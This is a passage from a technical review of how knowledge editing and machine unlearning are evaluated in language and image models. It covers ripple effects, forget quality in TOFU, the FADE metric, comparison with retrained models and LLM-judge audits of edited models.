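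This is less of a problem for the RippleBench curves, because the original model's average accuracy was high at every distance. It matters more when comparing individual topics, where the small number of questions is also a problem. With five questions per topic, a single changed answer moves the accuracy by 20 points. Each distance has an average of more than 1,700 questions, so the random error is about one percentage point if the questions are independent. The test can therefore measure the loss fairly precisely at a given distance, such as rank 50, but not for a single topic, such as herd immunity.

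### Differences between subjects and levels of knowledge

*KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sorts questions by subject and level instead of distance. It uses GPT-4o to build networks of facts in biology, economics, history and physics, each with three levels. The root level covers broad questions, such as what the DNA double helix is. The intermediate level covers consequences, such as how the double helix changed molecular biology, and the leaf level covers more specific consequences, such as its influence on forensic science.

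The researchers changed facts in 13 models with 1 billion to 123 billion parameters. They used AlphaEdit for editing and ReLearn for unlearning, with 1 to 10,000 training examples. They then used four-option questions to test whether the models had adopted the changes. Their version of unlearning trains the model toward a replacement answer, so it resembles editing more than unlearning usually does.

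History had the lowest update accuracy of the four subjects, and sometimes barely changed even with many training examples. Luo and colleagues conclude that some subjects resist change more than others, and that standard test sets are wrong to treat all subjects alike. The evidence for a difference between whole subjects is weak. Average accuracies in this comparison run from about 22 to 32 per cent, where guessing among four options would give 25. The paper also describes building the questions around a single fact. Its examples are the discovery of the double helix in 1953, the Phillips curve in economics, the signing of the Declaration of Independence in 1776, and the publication of general relativity in 1915. A model may simply be more certain of the date of the Declaration than of the other facts. Testing whether history itself is harder to change would require many facts from each subject,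 matched for the model's starting confidence.

The paper has somewhat better evidence on how changes spread. Luo and colleagues classified the failures in open-ended answers. Related facts that should have stayed the same changed in 35 per cent of the failures after editing and 15 per cent of those after unlearning. The old fact survived in 20 and 35 per cent respectively, and the new fact contradicted related ones in 30 and 12 per cent. A single failure can apparently count in several categories, since the paper's editing figures add up to 130 per cent. These are shares of failures, so they don't show how often each method fails.

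The results don't settle which level editing harms most. The paper's summary of findings puts the greatest unwanted spread at the higher levels, but its results section puts it at the lower ones. The paper also assigns questions to levels inconsistently. The question of when scientists discovered the double helix is a leaf question in its overview and a root question in its list of templates.

Luo and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between the original and changed models. They took logarithms and rescaled the results to between 0 and 1 for each model, so the values rank the divergences but don't show how many times larger one is than another. With one training example, the rescaled KL was 0.140 for editing and 0.014 for unlearning; with 10,000 examples, it was 0.652 and 0.883. The amount of training data can therefore affect which method changes a model more.

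### Which facts cause side effects and which suffer them

Training a model on invented facts lets researchers control what it knows before an edit. In *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-type models with 6, 12 and 24 layers on artificial networks of 200 entities and 50 relations. Each fact was a three-token sentence made up of a subject, a relation and an object. In one network, any two entities were equally likely to be linked, while in the other a few entities had many links and most had few, as in real data. All the models recalled at least 99 per cent of the facts correctly, so differences in starting accuracy can't explain the results.

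The researchers then edited facts with ROME and checked other facts that shared either the edited fact's subject or its relation. After an edit to Watts Humphrey's employer, for example, his birthplace would share the subject, and Mike's employer would share the relation.

| Network | Layers | Same-subject facts kept | Same-relation facts kept | Correlation of damage with subject's links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
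| Even links | 6 | 57.2% | 99.96% | 0.26 |
| Even links | 12 | 39.6% | 99.8% | 0.32 |
| Even links | 24 | 35.9% | 99.1% | 0.33 |
| Few hubs | 6 | 47.6% | 99.9% | 0.82 |
| Few hubs | 12 | 24.8% | 99.9% | 0.89 |
| Few hubs | 24 | 16.5% | 99.8% | 0.94 |

Nearly all the damage was to other facts about the edited subject. This fits how ROME works, since it changes what the model retrieves for the subject's key. The unrelated prompts in CounterFact keep the relation and change the subject, so they test the kind of fact that ROME damaged least in this experiment. A test such as RippleEdits, which also includes questions about the same person's other relatives, is more likely to detect the damage.

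The edited models were tiny and had learned nothing else, and the pattern may not hold after many edits to a larger model. After Rizwan and colleagues made 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, for example, the most likely token often changed on prompts about other subjects too.

In the network with hubs, edits to subjects with many links did much more damage. This may be largely because those subjects have more facts to break. Takahashi and colleagues measure damage as the fall in the model's accuracy, and most of the broken facts share the edited subject. An edit that breaks half of a subject's other facts breaks 20 if the subject has 40 and 2 if it has 4. Correlating a subject's number of links with the share of its other facts broken would show whether facts about well-connected subjects are more fragile.

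Takahashi and colleagues also examined how far each edit moved the subject's internal representation. Larger movements were correlated with more damage in five of the six models, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.71. The exception was the 24-layer model of the hub network, where the correlation was −0.05.

In all six models, when an edit changed other facts about the same subject, the relations of those facts were more similar to the edited relation than the relations of the unchanged facts were. In the 6-layer model of the evenly linked network, for example, the average similarity was 0.59 for changed facts and 0.49 for unchanged ones. An edit to Humphrey's employer would therefore be more likely to change where the model says he teaches than where it says he was born.

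Two other proposed risk factors have weaker support. The paper reports that facts changed more often when many other answers had similar internal representations, but the averages differ only slightly in most models, and in one the difference is reversed. The paper also finds that changed facts had more "distorted" representations. It measures distortion by dividing how far a fact's final representation moved by how far its subject's representation moved. This calculation requires the edited model, so it can't identify fragile facts in advance, and facts whose answers changed will tend to score higher whatever they were like before the edit.

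### Searching harmless subjects for failures

All these profiles cover only topics that someone chose to include. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) instead searched for harmless questions that a model could answer before unlearning but not afterwards. They call these failures knowledge holes.

They took keywords from the forget set and had a language model write harmless questions about them. If a harmful text described mixing two chemicals, an adjacent question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking. To search beyond these adjacent questions, they used reinforcement learning to train another model to write questions that the unlearned model answered badly. A filter removed invalid questions and any that could be answered from the forget set.

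GPT-4o mini scored answers from 1 to 10. The first three methods in the table removed material on drugs, weapons and banned substances from Mistral-7B-Instruct, and RMU removed material on hazardous biology from Zephyr-7B. Each cell gives the values before and after unlearning.

| Method | Adjacent questions | Questions found by search | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 7.26 → 3.45 | 5.88 → 1.13 | 53.5% → 51.2% |
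| GAKL | 7.26 → 2.26 | 6.10 → 1.13 | 53.5% → 51.6% |
| NPOGD | 7.26 → 3.66 | 6.22 → 1.19 | 53.5% → 53.6% |
| RMU | 7.85 → 4.50 | 7.75 → 1.04 | 58.5% → 57.4% |

MMLU scores suggest that the four methods did almost no damage. GAKL did worst on adjacent questions, even though it penalizes KL divergence from the original model on retained data. The retained data was 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and the penalty evidently did not protect topics close to the forget set.

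After RMU, the answers to 74 of the 75 questions found by search (98.7 per cent) got the lowest score. The search had kept only questions whose answers got that score, so the figure proves that such failures exist but doesn't measure how common they are. The adjacent questions are a fairer test, because Ko and colleagues wrote them without looking at the unlearned models' answers. Between 32 and 75 per cent of the answers to those questions got the lowest score, depending on the method, compared with none before unlearning.

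For the three methods that removed material on drugs and weapons, the search found failures on cooking, mythology, entertainment and everyday life. One model, asked how to tell whether a mushroom is edible, just repeated the word "here". For RMU, the failures stayed mostly within virology, vaccines and related subjects. The search's starting questions could explain part of this difference. For RMU, the search started with questions related to the biology texts and questions based on general Wikipedia text, while for the other three methods it started with questions related to the harmful material and questions from TruthfulQA.

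Ko and colleagues suggest that multiple-choice tests overestimate how much knowledge survives, because a model can pick the right option and still be unable to write an answer. If so, RippleBench may underestimate the practical damage near its target. But a model that writes gibberish about mushrooms may have lost only the ability to put what it knows about them into words. Asking the same questions in both formats would help to show whether it lost the knowledge or just the ability to express it.

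Most of the damage from LLMU came late in training. At step 600, only 4 per cent of its replies to the harmful prompts were still harmful, and its average on adjacent questions was 7.01. By step 740, none of the replies were harmful, but the average had fallen to 3.45. The result also varies widely between runs. When Ko and colleagues repeated LLMU with three random seeds, this time training all the model's weights, the average on adjacent questions was 5.24 with a standard deviation of 2.05. A profile from a single run may therefore not represent the method well.

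The holes were difficult to repair. Further training on the failed questions raised the adjacent average above 7, but harmful replies returned, at 10 per cent with ordinary training and 90 per cent with a KL penalty. Ko and colleagues then added the failed questions to the retained data and repeated the unlearning three times. Harmful replies stayed at zero, but each new search found more questions on which the model averaged less than 1.2.

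### Nearby and unrelated concepts in image models

In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) separated spillover from general damage in an image model. They erased concepts such as "horse" from Stable Diffusion v1.4, then requested images of nearby concepts, such as donkeys, and of unrelated control concepts. An automatic classifier checked whether each image showed the requested concept. The difference between the preservation scores for the two groups, which they call the DamageGap, is the damage specific to nearby concepts.

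They tested 13 methods on dogs, bears, horses, cats and castles. The table gives averages for six methods. "Target erased" is the share of images that no longer show the concept when the prompt names it. The original model scores 100 on both preservation measures.

| Method | Target erased | Nearby preserved | Unrelated preserved | DamageGap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 80.6% | 88.6 | 99.3 | 10.7 |
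| ESD | 80.7% | 80.6 | 97.0 | 16.4 |
| TRUST | 94.2% | 76.4 | 98.0 | 21.6 |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5% | 71.5 | 99.4 | 27.9 |
| RECE | 99.4% | 56.1 | 93.5 | 37.4 |
| STEREO | 99.8% | 18.0 | 70.8 | 52.8 |

AdvUnlearn lost more than a quarter of its performance on nearby concepts, but it would look nearly harmless in a test of only unrelated ones. None of the 13 methods had both an erasure rate above 90 per cent and a nearby score above 80. The DamageGap should be reported with the scores for nearby and unrelated concepts, because a method that ruined images of both equally would have a gap of zero.

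RippleBench takes its distances from a separate embedding model, but Wang and colleagues use the internal activations of the image model itself. For each target, they compute the share of its activations that lie close to those of a nearby concept. This overlap is 0.27 for castles, 0.77 for cats and 0.89 for dogs. They argue that it sets a minimum on the damage any thorough erasure must do:

$$\gamma\ \ge\ \frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{L}.$$

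Here $\kappa$ is the overlap, $\varepsilon$ is the highest probability with which any prompt still produces the target, and $\gamma$ is the average movement of activations on prompts for other concepts. $L$ limits how quickly the probability of producing a concept can change as activations move. To remove horses, an edit has to move the activations that produce them by at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$, which also moves any activations that horses share with donkeys. The argument needs an extra assumption to connect $\kappa$ to $\gamma$, because $\kappa$ is a share of the horse's activations, while $\gamma$ is an average over prompts for every other concept, so $\kappa$ alone doesn't determine $\gamma$.

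The experiments are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. STEREO's nearby score fell steadily as overlap rose, from 32.0 for castles to 1.8 for dogs. Wang and colleagues then tested four methods on five more targets, with overlaps from 0.37 to 0.83. The average nearby score fell only from 65.0 to 58.8, and no individual method showed a significant correlation. On a newer model, SDXL, one method showed the same order across three targets. On FLUX, which has a different architecture, they could not measure overlap reliably, but the same method cut nearby scores to between 36 and 41 while unrelated scores stayed above 95.

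Wang and colleagues also measured how far STEREO moved the activations for nearby concepts, so displacement can be compared directly with damage. The activations moved almost equally far for the neighbors of cats (234.2) and horses (233.4), but the nearby score was 27.6 for cats and 14.7 for horses. For the neighbors of castles, the activations moved about a third as far (75.9), but the score was 32.0, only 4.4 points better than for cats.

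## Comparisons with a model retrained without the data

Most of the tests so far compare a changed model with the original. That works for unrelated prompts, where the outputs should stay the same, but not for a forget set, where they should change. A large distance from the original shows that an unlearning method had an effect, but not that the model's outputs now resemble those of a model trained without the data.

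Suppose a fictional engineer works at the Illinois Institute of Technology, and a company must remove the documents that name her employer. The company tries two unlearning methods. The table shows the probability of each answer when someone asks the model where she works.

| Answer | Original | Retrained | Unlearned A | Unlearned B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Institute of Technology | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
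| MIT | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| Stanford | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| "I don't know" | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.72 |

Both unlearned models are at a total variation distance of 0.70 from the original model, and both give the correct answer a probability of 0.20. Model A is only 0.05 from the retrained model, because it guesses among the same universities as the retrained model does. Model B is 0.67 from the retrained model, because it usually declines to answer.

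Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, found the same kind of gap in practice. They taught nine small models two sets of made-up facts, one to forget and one to keep, and trained a reference model for each without the first set. They compared methods at the same amount of forgetting. Methods that steer a model back toward its earlier state on the forgotten facts ended with a KL divergence of about 2 to 4 nats from the reference, while methods that lower the probability of the answers ended at about 5 to 7 nats.

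Those distances were measured on the wordings used in training. On new wordings, models that had looked close enough to the reference still had a loss on the forgotten facts 2.82 nats below that of a model that had never learned them. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives a text, so the lower loss shows that these models retained much of what they seemed to have forgotten.

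The retrained model used as the reference also varies between runs. When Yang and Yeung repeated the retraining, the results for individual facts shifted by up to 0.93 nats at the 90th percentile. It is unreasonable to expect an unlearned model to match one retrained model more closely than another retrained model does.

### Forget quality in TOFU

In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) made this comparison practical by inventing the data. Their benchmark has 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors, so a model can learn about these authors only from the benchmark. They trained one copy of a model on all the authors and another, the reference, on all but 2, 10 or 20 of them. Training the reference takes little compute because both copies start from the same pretrained model and differ only in a short final stage of training.

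The score starts with the truth ratio, which compares wrong answers with a rewording of the correct one:

$$R=\frac{\tfrac15\sum_{i=1}^{5}P(w_i\mid q)^{1/|w_i|}}{P(c\mid q)^{1/|c|}} .$$

Here $q$ is the question, $c$ is the reworded correct answer and the $w_i$ are five wrong ones. The exponents correct for the number of tokens in each answer. For a question about an author's genre, $c$ might name historical fiction and one of the $w_i$ might name romance. A model that knows the answer usually has a ratio well below 1.

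The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test then compares the unlearned model's ratios on the forget set with the reference's. For each value, it computes the share of each model's ratios at or below that value, then finds the largest gap between the two shares. Forget quality is the test's p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. A high p-value counts as good unlearning.

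Maini and colleagues tried four methods on Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5. When the models had to forget two authors, no method reached a p-value of 0.05. With larger forget sets, some models scored high but had become useless for other questions.

A p-value also depends on the number of questions, so it doesn't measure distance. If the largest gap is 0.2, the p-value is about 0.4 with the 40 questions on two authors, but about 0.0000002 with the 400 questions on twenty. The test also pools the questions, so it detects no difference if the reference has ratios of 0.2 and 0.8 on two questions and the unlearned model has 0.8 and 0.2.

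The choice of reference answers can matter even more. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tried to remove knowledge of two authors from Llama-3.1-8B using gradient ascent, which trains a model to do worse on the forget set. Forget quality, reported on a base-10 log scale where zero is perfect, improved from −20.73 to −5.03, but the model still reproduced answers from the forget set word for word.

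Replacing the reworded answers with the original ones lowered the score to −31.05. That number is suspect because, with one ratio per question, an exact calculation on 40 questions can't give a score below about −22.7. The failure itself is clear from the model's answers.

The opposite error also occurs when a model stops using the reference wording but still reveals the fact. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, a 2025 paper on misleading unlearning scores, gives the example of a question about which language an author in the TOFU dataset writes in. After unlearning, the probability of the reference answer fell from 0.98 to 0.06 and its word overlap with the model's reply fell from 1.00 to 0.20, but the reply still contained the key word, "English".

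Researchers still use TOFU in different ways. *TULIP* (2026) keeps the test against a model trained only on the retain set. *KUDA* (2026) instead treats a truth ratio near 1 as successful forgetting. A retrained model's ratio may not be near 1, because an author's name can make some answers more plausible than others.

### FADE: each model scores the other's answers

Cho and colleagues proposed a measure called Functional Alignment for Distributional Equivalence (FADE), which needs no reference answers. It works as follows:

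1. Both models get the same question, and each writes 100 answers. The sampling doesn't exclude unlikely tokens.
2. For each answer from the retrained model, the researchers compute how much more probable it is under that model than under the unlearned one. They average the logarithms of these ratios.
3. They do the same for the unlearned model's answers, with the ratio reversed.
4. They add the absolute values of the two averages.

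With $R$ for the retrained model and $U$ for the unlearned one, this estimates

$$\mathrm{FADE}=\mathrm{KL}(R\,\|\,U)+\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,R).$$

In the example of the engineer, FADE is 0.013 for model A and 3.29 for model B. FADE's first term is large when the unlearned model no longer gives answers that the retrained model would give, and its second term is large when the unlearned model gives answers that the retrained model would not. Sampling noise can make an estimate negative, and taking absolute values keeps it from canceling a positive one. To find out how low a realistic score can be, Cho and colleagues also computed FADE between models retrained with different random seeds.

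They tested five methods on Llama-3.1-8B, with 1, 5 and 10 per cent of TOFU as the forget set. None came close to the score that retrained models get when compared with each other. NPO often leveled off far from that score, as did DPO, which trains the model to prefer other answers. Gradient ascent and gradient difference (GradDiff) moved further from the retrained model as unlearning went on.

One question asks for the profession of an author's father. A retrained model hasn't been trained on the answer, so its most likely answers are guesses, including a videographer, a dermatologist in Taipei and a massage therapist. Two models retrained with other seeds gave its ten most likely answers losses of 0.9 to 10.6 nats. The same answers had losses of 14 to 25 nats with DPO and 1,608 to 2,112 nats with gradient ascent, which only repeated the word "narratives". Another method, IHL, repeated the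 word "the", although its forget quality on the 10 per cent set was nearly perfect.

FADE can rise after unlearning without the model knowing more about the forget set. The original model knew the answer, but it wrote fluent sentences about the father, so its outputs could be closer to the retrained model's than a broken model's are. Because FADE has no upper limit, differences between very high scores are also a poor guide to how much knowledge remains.

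Cho and colleagues found the same pattern in an image model, Stable Diffusion v1.5. These are the results for removing Van Gogh's style.

| Model | Images not classified as Van Gogh | FADE |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0% | 108.2 |
| EDiff | 98% | 327.8 |
| ESD | 100% | 209.4 |
| SalUn | 26% | 216.9 |
| SHS | 88% | 149.2 |
| Retrained with another seed | 99% | 1.9 |

For Van Gogh, Monet and Picasso, every method left the model further from the retrained model than the original model was. When someone asks for a Van Gogh, the retrained models consistently produce pictures in another recognizable style, while EDiff and ESD produce pictures with hardly any style. An outsider could infer from this lack of style which artist the developers removed.

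The image results are less reliable than the text results. FADE has to approximate the probability of an image from the model's errors in removing noise. The retrained models also weren't exact references, because they were trained without any of the three artists, while each unlearned model had to forget only one. But the gap between 1.9 and 149 is probably too large for these problems to explain.

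### Damage close to the forgotten examples

FADE averages over questions, which can hide where the unlearned and retrained models differ. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) instead compares the models on individual examples, according to how close each is to the target. The ripple curves in RippleBench also measure change by closeness to the target, but relative to the original model. When the reference is a retrained model, changes that retraining would also cause don't count as damage.

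Their theory begins with linear regression, where a model predicts a number from a vector of features. Someone deletes one training example, with features $x_f$, and runs $T$ steps of gradient ascent on it. For a retained example with features $x_q$, the expected squared error then exceeds the retrained model's by

$$\langle x_q,x_f\rangle^2\; c\,\sigma^2$$

plus a term that shrinks as the training set grows. Here $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the data, and $c$ depends on $T$, the step size and $x_f$, but not on $x_q$. The inner product $\langle x_q,x_f\rangle$ measures how well the two examples align.

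This is because each step changes the model's weights only in the direction of $x_f$, so it changes the prediction for another example only to the extent that its vector points in the same direction. If all the vectors have the same length, an example with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the deleted one has nine times as much excess error as one with a similarity of 0.3. For an example at right angles to the deleted one, the only excess error is the small extra term.

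Dolgova and Stich prove a related result for random labeling, which trains the model on the forget set with random labels. If this training continues long enough, a two-class model drifts toward 50–50 predictions, not toward the retrained model. Further training on all the retained data can restore agreement with the retrained model on those examples, but not necessarily on new examples that resemble the forgotten ones. A test on the retained data alone could therefore miss the remaining damage.

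They checked the theory on artificial data and on handwritten digits. After they removed the digit 9, the digits whose internal representations were closest to it lost the most accuracy relative to a retrained model. They then trained a network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and removed half of the couch images. The table gives the accuracy on each group of images, averaged over five runs.

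| Method | All retained images | All test images | Retained couches | Test couches | Deleted couches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 99.9% | 72.1% | 99.7% | 49.6% | 47.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 98.6% | 69.6% | 66.6% | 31.0% | 68.6% |
| Influence unlearning | 99.6% | 71.5% | 74.6% | 32.0% | 70.6% |
| Random labels | 94.6% | 67.9% | 88.2% | 50.2% | 73.2% |
| Local teacher | 99.4% | 70.8% | 97.4% | 43.0% | 53.4% |

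Influence unlearning, which estimates how the deleted images affected the weights, came within a percentage point of the retrained model's accuracy across all retained images and across all test images. On retained couches, its accuracy was 25 points lower than the retrained model's. The retrained model correctly classified nearly half of the deleted couches because it had learned from the remaining ones, so a method that cut accuracy on the deleted couches to zero would have lowered it further than retraining did.

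After gradient ascent, the model was about equally accurate on retained and deleted pictures of couches, while the retrained model was 52 points more accurate on the retained ones. Gradient ascent had made the model worse at couches in general without removing what it had learned from particular pictures.

The last method in the table is Dolgova and Stich's own. It trains a small network on retained images similar to the deleted ones, then uses that network's predictions as labels for the forget set. When they used the most dissimilar images instead, accuracy on the deleted couch images fell to 15.9 per cent, far below the retrained model's 47.4 per cent.

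The pattern held for five other classes and for a different type of network on photographs of house numbers. All of these models classify images, so the size of the effect could be very different in a language model.

### When nobody can afford to retrain

The obvious objection to this standard is that a company able to retrain its model wouldn't need unlearning. Retraining a small network just for a test is feasible, however. Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, judge their method on image classifiers partly by how close the unlearned model's accuracy on the forget set is to a retrained model's. Repeating the pretraining of a large language model is much less feasible.

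Yoon and colleagues reply that a standard isn't wrong just because it is hard to reach. They suggest repeating only the stage of training that used the forget set, running a smaller retraining study, or using a version of the model saved before it was trained on the forget set. Researchers should then state what the substitute leaves out. For example, a saved version also lacks everything the model learned later from data it was supposed to keep.

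Miao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning*, try to correct for this. They consider a developer who trains an open model further on private data, some of which must later be removed. The original open model isn't a fair reference, even though it wasn't trained on the private data, because the data that the developer keeps has also changed the outputs of the model trained on it.

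Their method uses validation questions that resemble the private data but took no part in the training. It compares the open and unlearned models by the probabilities they give to the essential words of each answer, such as "J.K. Rowling" in a sentence naming the author of the Harry Potter books. Let $S_f$ be the Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap between the two models on the forget set, and $S_v$ the gap on the validation questions. The corrected gap is

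$$S_{\text{corr}}=S_f-\min(S_v,S_f).$$

If $S_f$ is 0.30 and $S_v$ is 0.22, the corrected gap is 0.08. The method converts this gap into a p-value, and a high p-value counts as good unlearning.

Miao and colleagues checked the method against retrained models, using 100 random sets of validation questions. They applied it to a model with no unlearning and to a fully retrained one, making 200 comparisons each for Phi-1.5 and Llama-2-7B. The results closely matched those from a direct comparison with the retrained model, except for one outlier with Phi-1.5. No unlearning and full retraining are the two easiest cases, though, and the check didn't include partly unlearned or damaged models.

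If unlearning makes a model write gibberish on every subject, both gaps will be large, and subtracting one from the other will remove most of the damage from the score, so the model could appear to have forgotten perfectly. Even without such damage, the subtraction is inexact, as it is for the KL from training noise, so the corrected gap could be near zero while the unlearned and retrained models were far apart. The score is therefore safest when used with a test of general ability.

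Yang and Yeung's substitute for comparison with a retrained model compares the facts to be forgotten with similar facts that the model never learned. If the unlearned model still has a lower loss on the facts to be forgotten, after an adjustment for the base model's loss on each, it hasn't forgotten them and fails the test. The models with no unlearning failed in all 45 combinations of model and random seed, and the retrained models passed in 44.

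However, passing the test is weak evidence of success, because only 28 per cent of the unlearned models that passed were statistically equivalent to one that had never learned the facts. Deliberately lowering the scores of the forgotten answers also defeated the full set of tests in 12 of the 45 cases.

Developers train language models in stages, and the order of the stages affects the result. Yu, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* that many unlearning methods use only the forget set and ignore this order. For linear models, they prove that if two models learned the same data in different orders, gradient ascent eventually makes their predictions diverge exponentially. At most one of them can then match a given retrained model.

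They also trained Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on four datasets in four different orders, then unlearned the one that had taught the models to refuse unsafe requests. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of the refusals by 14.9 when that dataset came first in training and by 2.9 when it came last.

These experiments show that the order matters, but they don't measure the distance to any retrained model. One could give each model its own reference, retrained in the same order without the forget set. That might keep the standard usable for short runs of unlearning. It wouldn't help with long runs in the linear case, because the gap between the unlearned models keeps growing while their two references stay fixed. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that use the retain set.

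### Whether suppression counts as unlearning

In a June 2026 position paper, Yoon and colleagues use "unlearning" only for matching a model retrained without the data, which excludes methods that aim only to stop certain answers. They say WMDP measures the suppression of a capability, and RWKU, a test on real-world knowledge, measures how robust suppression is. They count TOFU as a test of unlearning only if researchers keep its comparison with the retrained model.

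The best argument for comparing with a retrained model is that training on the forget set can improve abilities that reach beyond it. Suppose a developer trains a model on another company's worked solutions to math problems without permission, and later has to remove them. The model could refuse every question in that dataset and still be better at mathematics from having trained on it, so a test of refusals can't show that the influence is gone. A model retrained without the solutions would lack any ability that came only from them.

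A model retrained without the data is a poor target when the aim is to keep a model from helping someone make a weapon. The retrained model may still work out a dangerous answer from textbooks in the retain set, and an unlearned model that refuses would then score worse for differing from it. The relevant measurements are how often the unlearned model gives dangerous help, including when requests are reworded or the model is trained further, and how much its harmless answers change.

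Matching a retrained model can also be the wrong aim when the goal is privacy. A model retrained without any data about someone's father may still confidently call him a dermatologist, and FADE gives an unlearned model a better score for making the same guess. A person who asked for deletion might well prefer a refusal. Yoon and colleagues accept that retrained models can invent facts, but reply that preventing this is a separate goal from removing the influence of data.

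They also argue that suppression often fails when someone rewords the question or trains the model a little more. This is a good reason to test suppression more thoroughly, but it doesn't make suppression the wrong goal. The established use of "unlearning" would be difficult to change, but a qualifier, as in "data unlearning" or "behavior unlearning", would remove most of the confusion. Yoon and colleagues call this a reasonable compromise, as long as papers claiming to remove the influence of data measure their success against a retrained model or a stated substitute.

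## Audits of the text that edited models write

Researchers can also measure displacement by having the original and changed models generate text freely, then testing whether a judge can tell which model wrote which text. This requires neither a retrained model nor access to probabilities. The judge can be a person, a language model or a trained classifier. If it does better than guessing, the outputs differ, and its success rate indicates by how much.

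### Turning a judge's success into a number

Suppose a judge scores texts from 0 to 100 by how much they resemble the original model's writing. It gives 80 and 60 to two texts from the original model, and 70 and 20 to two from the edited one. Of the four possible pairs of an original text and an edited one, the original scores higher in three. The AUC is this share, here 0.75, with ties counting as half. AUC stands for "area under the curve", because it is also the area under a graph of the judge's correct identifications against its false alarms.

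An AUC of 1 means every original text scored higher than every edited one. At 0.5, the scores separate the texts no better than random numbers would, so this judge has detected no difference, though a better judge might. A value well below 0.5 means the judge can separate the texts but usually scores the edited ones higher.

AUC also sets a minimum for the total variation distance between the two models' texts on the same prompts:

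$$\mathrm{TV}\ \ge\ 1-\sqrt{2\,(1-\mathrm{AUC})}.$$

This holds because no judge can do better than guessing where the two distributions overlap. An AUC of 0.71 implies a total variation of at least 0.24, and an AUC of 0.59 implies at least 0.09.

### Finding a description and testing it blind

A success rate alone doesn't show what changed. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) therefore ask one language model to describe the difference in words and another to test the description. Their method has five steps:

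1. They group prompts by topic. One collection, Persona, has 135 ready-made topics, each with 1,000 statements about a personality trait, belief or goal, and asks the model whether it would say such a thing. The second, BOLD, has the openings of Wikipedia sentences for the model to finish, in 50 groups. The third is TruthfulQA, in 15 groups.
2. The original and changed models reply to the same prompts in up to 112 tokens.
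3. For each topic, GPT-5 reads about 20 replies from each model and describes the difference in no more than 100 words.
4. A cheaper model, Qwen3-Next-80B, acts as the judge. It reads the description and a single new text, without knowing which model wrote it, and scores how well the text fits the original model. These texts come from prompts that GPT-5 didn't see.
5. The researchers compute the AUC and test whether it exceeds 0.5 by more than chance would explain.

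Testing so many topics would produce false alarms, so Pope and colleagues limit them with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. They sort the p-values from smallest to largest and find the last one that is no greater than 0.05 times its rank divided by the number of tests. They count the difference with that p-value, and all those ranked before it, as confirmed. On average, at most about 5 per cent of the confirmed differences should be false.

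To check the method, they planted differences by telling a Gemini model to answer like someone with a particular trait, such as an interest in music or a belief in Buddhism, and compared it with the same model without the instruction. They tried 36 traits four times each. Every time, GPT-5 identified the trait from at least one topic that was not about it, and on average it did so from 65 per cent of such topics. The rate was only 10 per cent for opposition to LGBTQ rights, which the Gemini model rarely expressed even when told to. The planted differences were large, with an average AUC of 0.94, so the check doesn't show how well the method finds subtle ones.

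### Ten edits and one unlearned model

Pope and colleagues then audited three changed models. They made the first by using ROME to insert ten facts from ZsRE into Llama-3-8B, one after another. The second is a version of Llama-2-7B that Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich trained in 2023 to forget Harry Potter. The third is an example of a much broader change, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. The table gives averages over three runs. The AUCs cover only the confirmed differences, first on new texts from the same topic and then on texts from other topics.

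| Change | Prompts | Confirmed differences | AUC, same topic | AUC, other topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten ROME edits | Persona | 41.0 of 135 | 0.626 | 0.571 |
| | BOLD | 37.3 of 50 | 0.709 | 0.608 |
| | TruthfulQA | 12.7 of 15 | 0.705 | 0.681 |
| Harry Potter unlearning | Persona | 0 of 135 | – | – |
| | BOLD | 10.0 of 50 | 0.588 | 0.551 |
| | TruthfulQA | 0.7 of 15 | 0.578 | 0.536 |
| Reasoning training | Persona | 108 of 135 | 0.740 | 0.686 |
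| | BOLD | 25.3 of 50 | 0.703 | 0.636 |
| | TruthfulQA | 12.7 of 15 | 0.707 | 0.661 |

The paper's discussion of these results swaps the BOLD and TruthfulQA counts. TruthfulQA had only 15 topics, so it can't have produced 37 differences.

On BOLD, the ten edits led to more confirmed differences than the reasoning training did. This is partly because the judge read 200 texts per description for the edits and only 120 for the reasoning training, and smaller differences are easier to confirm with more texts. The average AUCs were nearly equal, though, so on these prompts ten one-fact edits were about as detectable from the text as a broad retraining. For the unlearned model, the judge read 400 texts per description and still confirmed very few differences, which is good evidence that the model's typical replies to these prompts had changed only slightly.

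### What the edited model wrote about

The ten edits had worked by the usual scores. The average success rate was 98 per cent on both the original questions and rewordings of them, and average locality was 80 per cent. But the edited model also showed some odd new behaviours.

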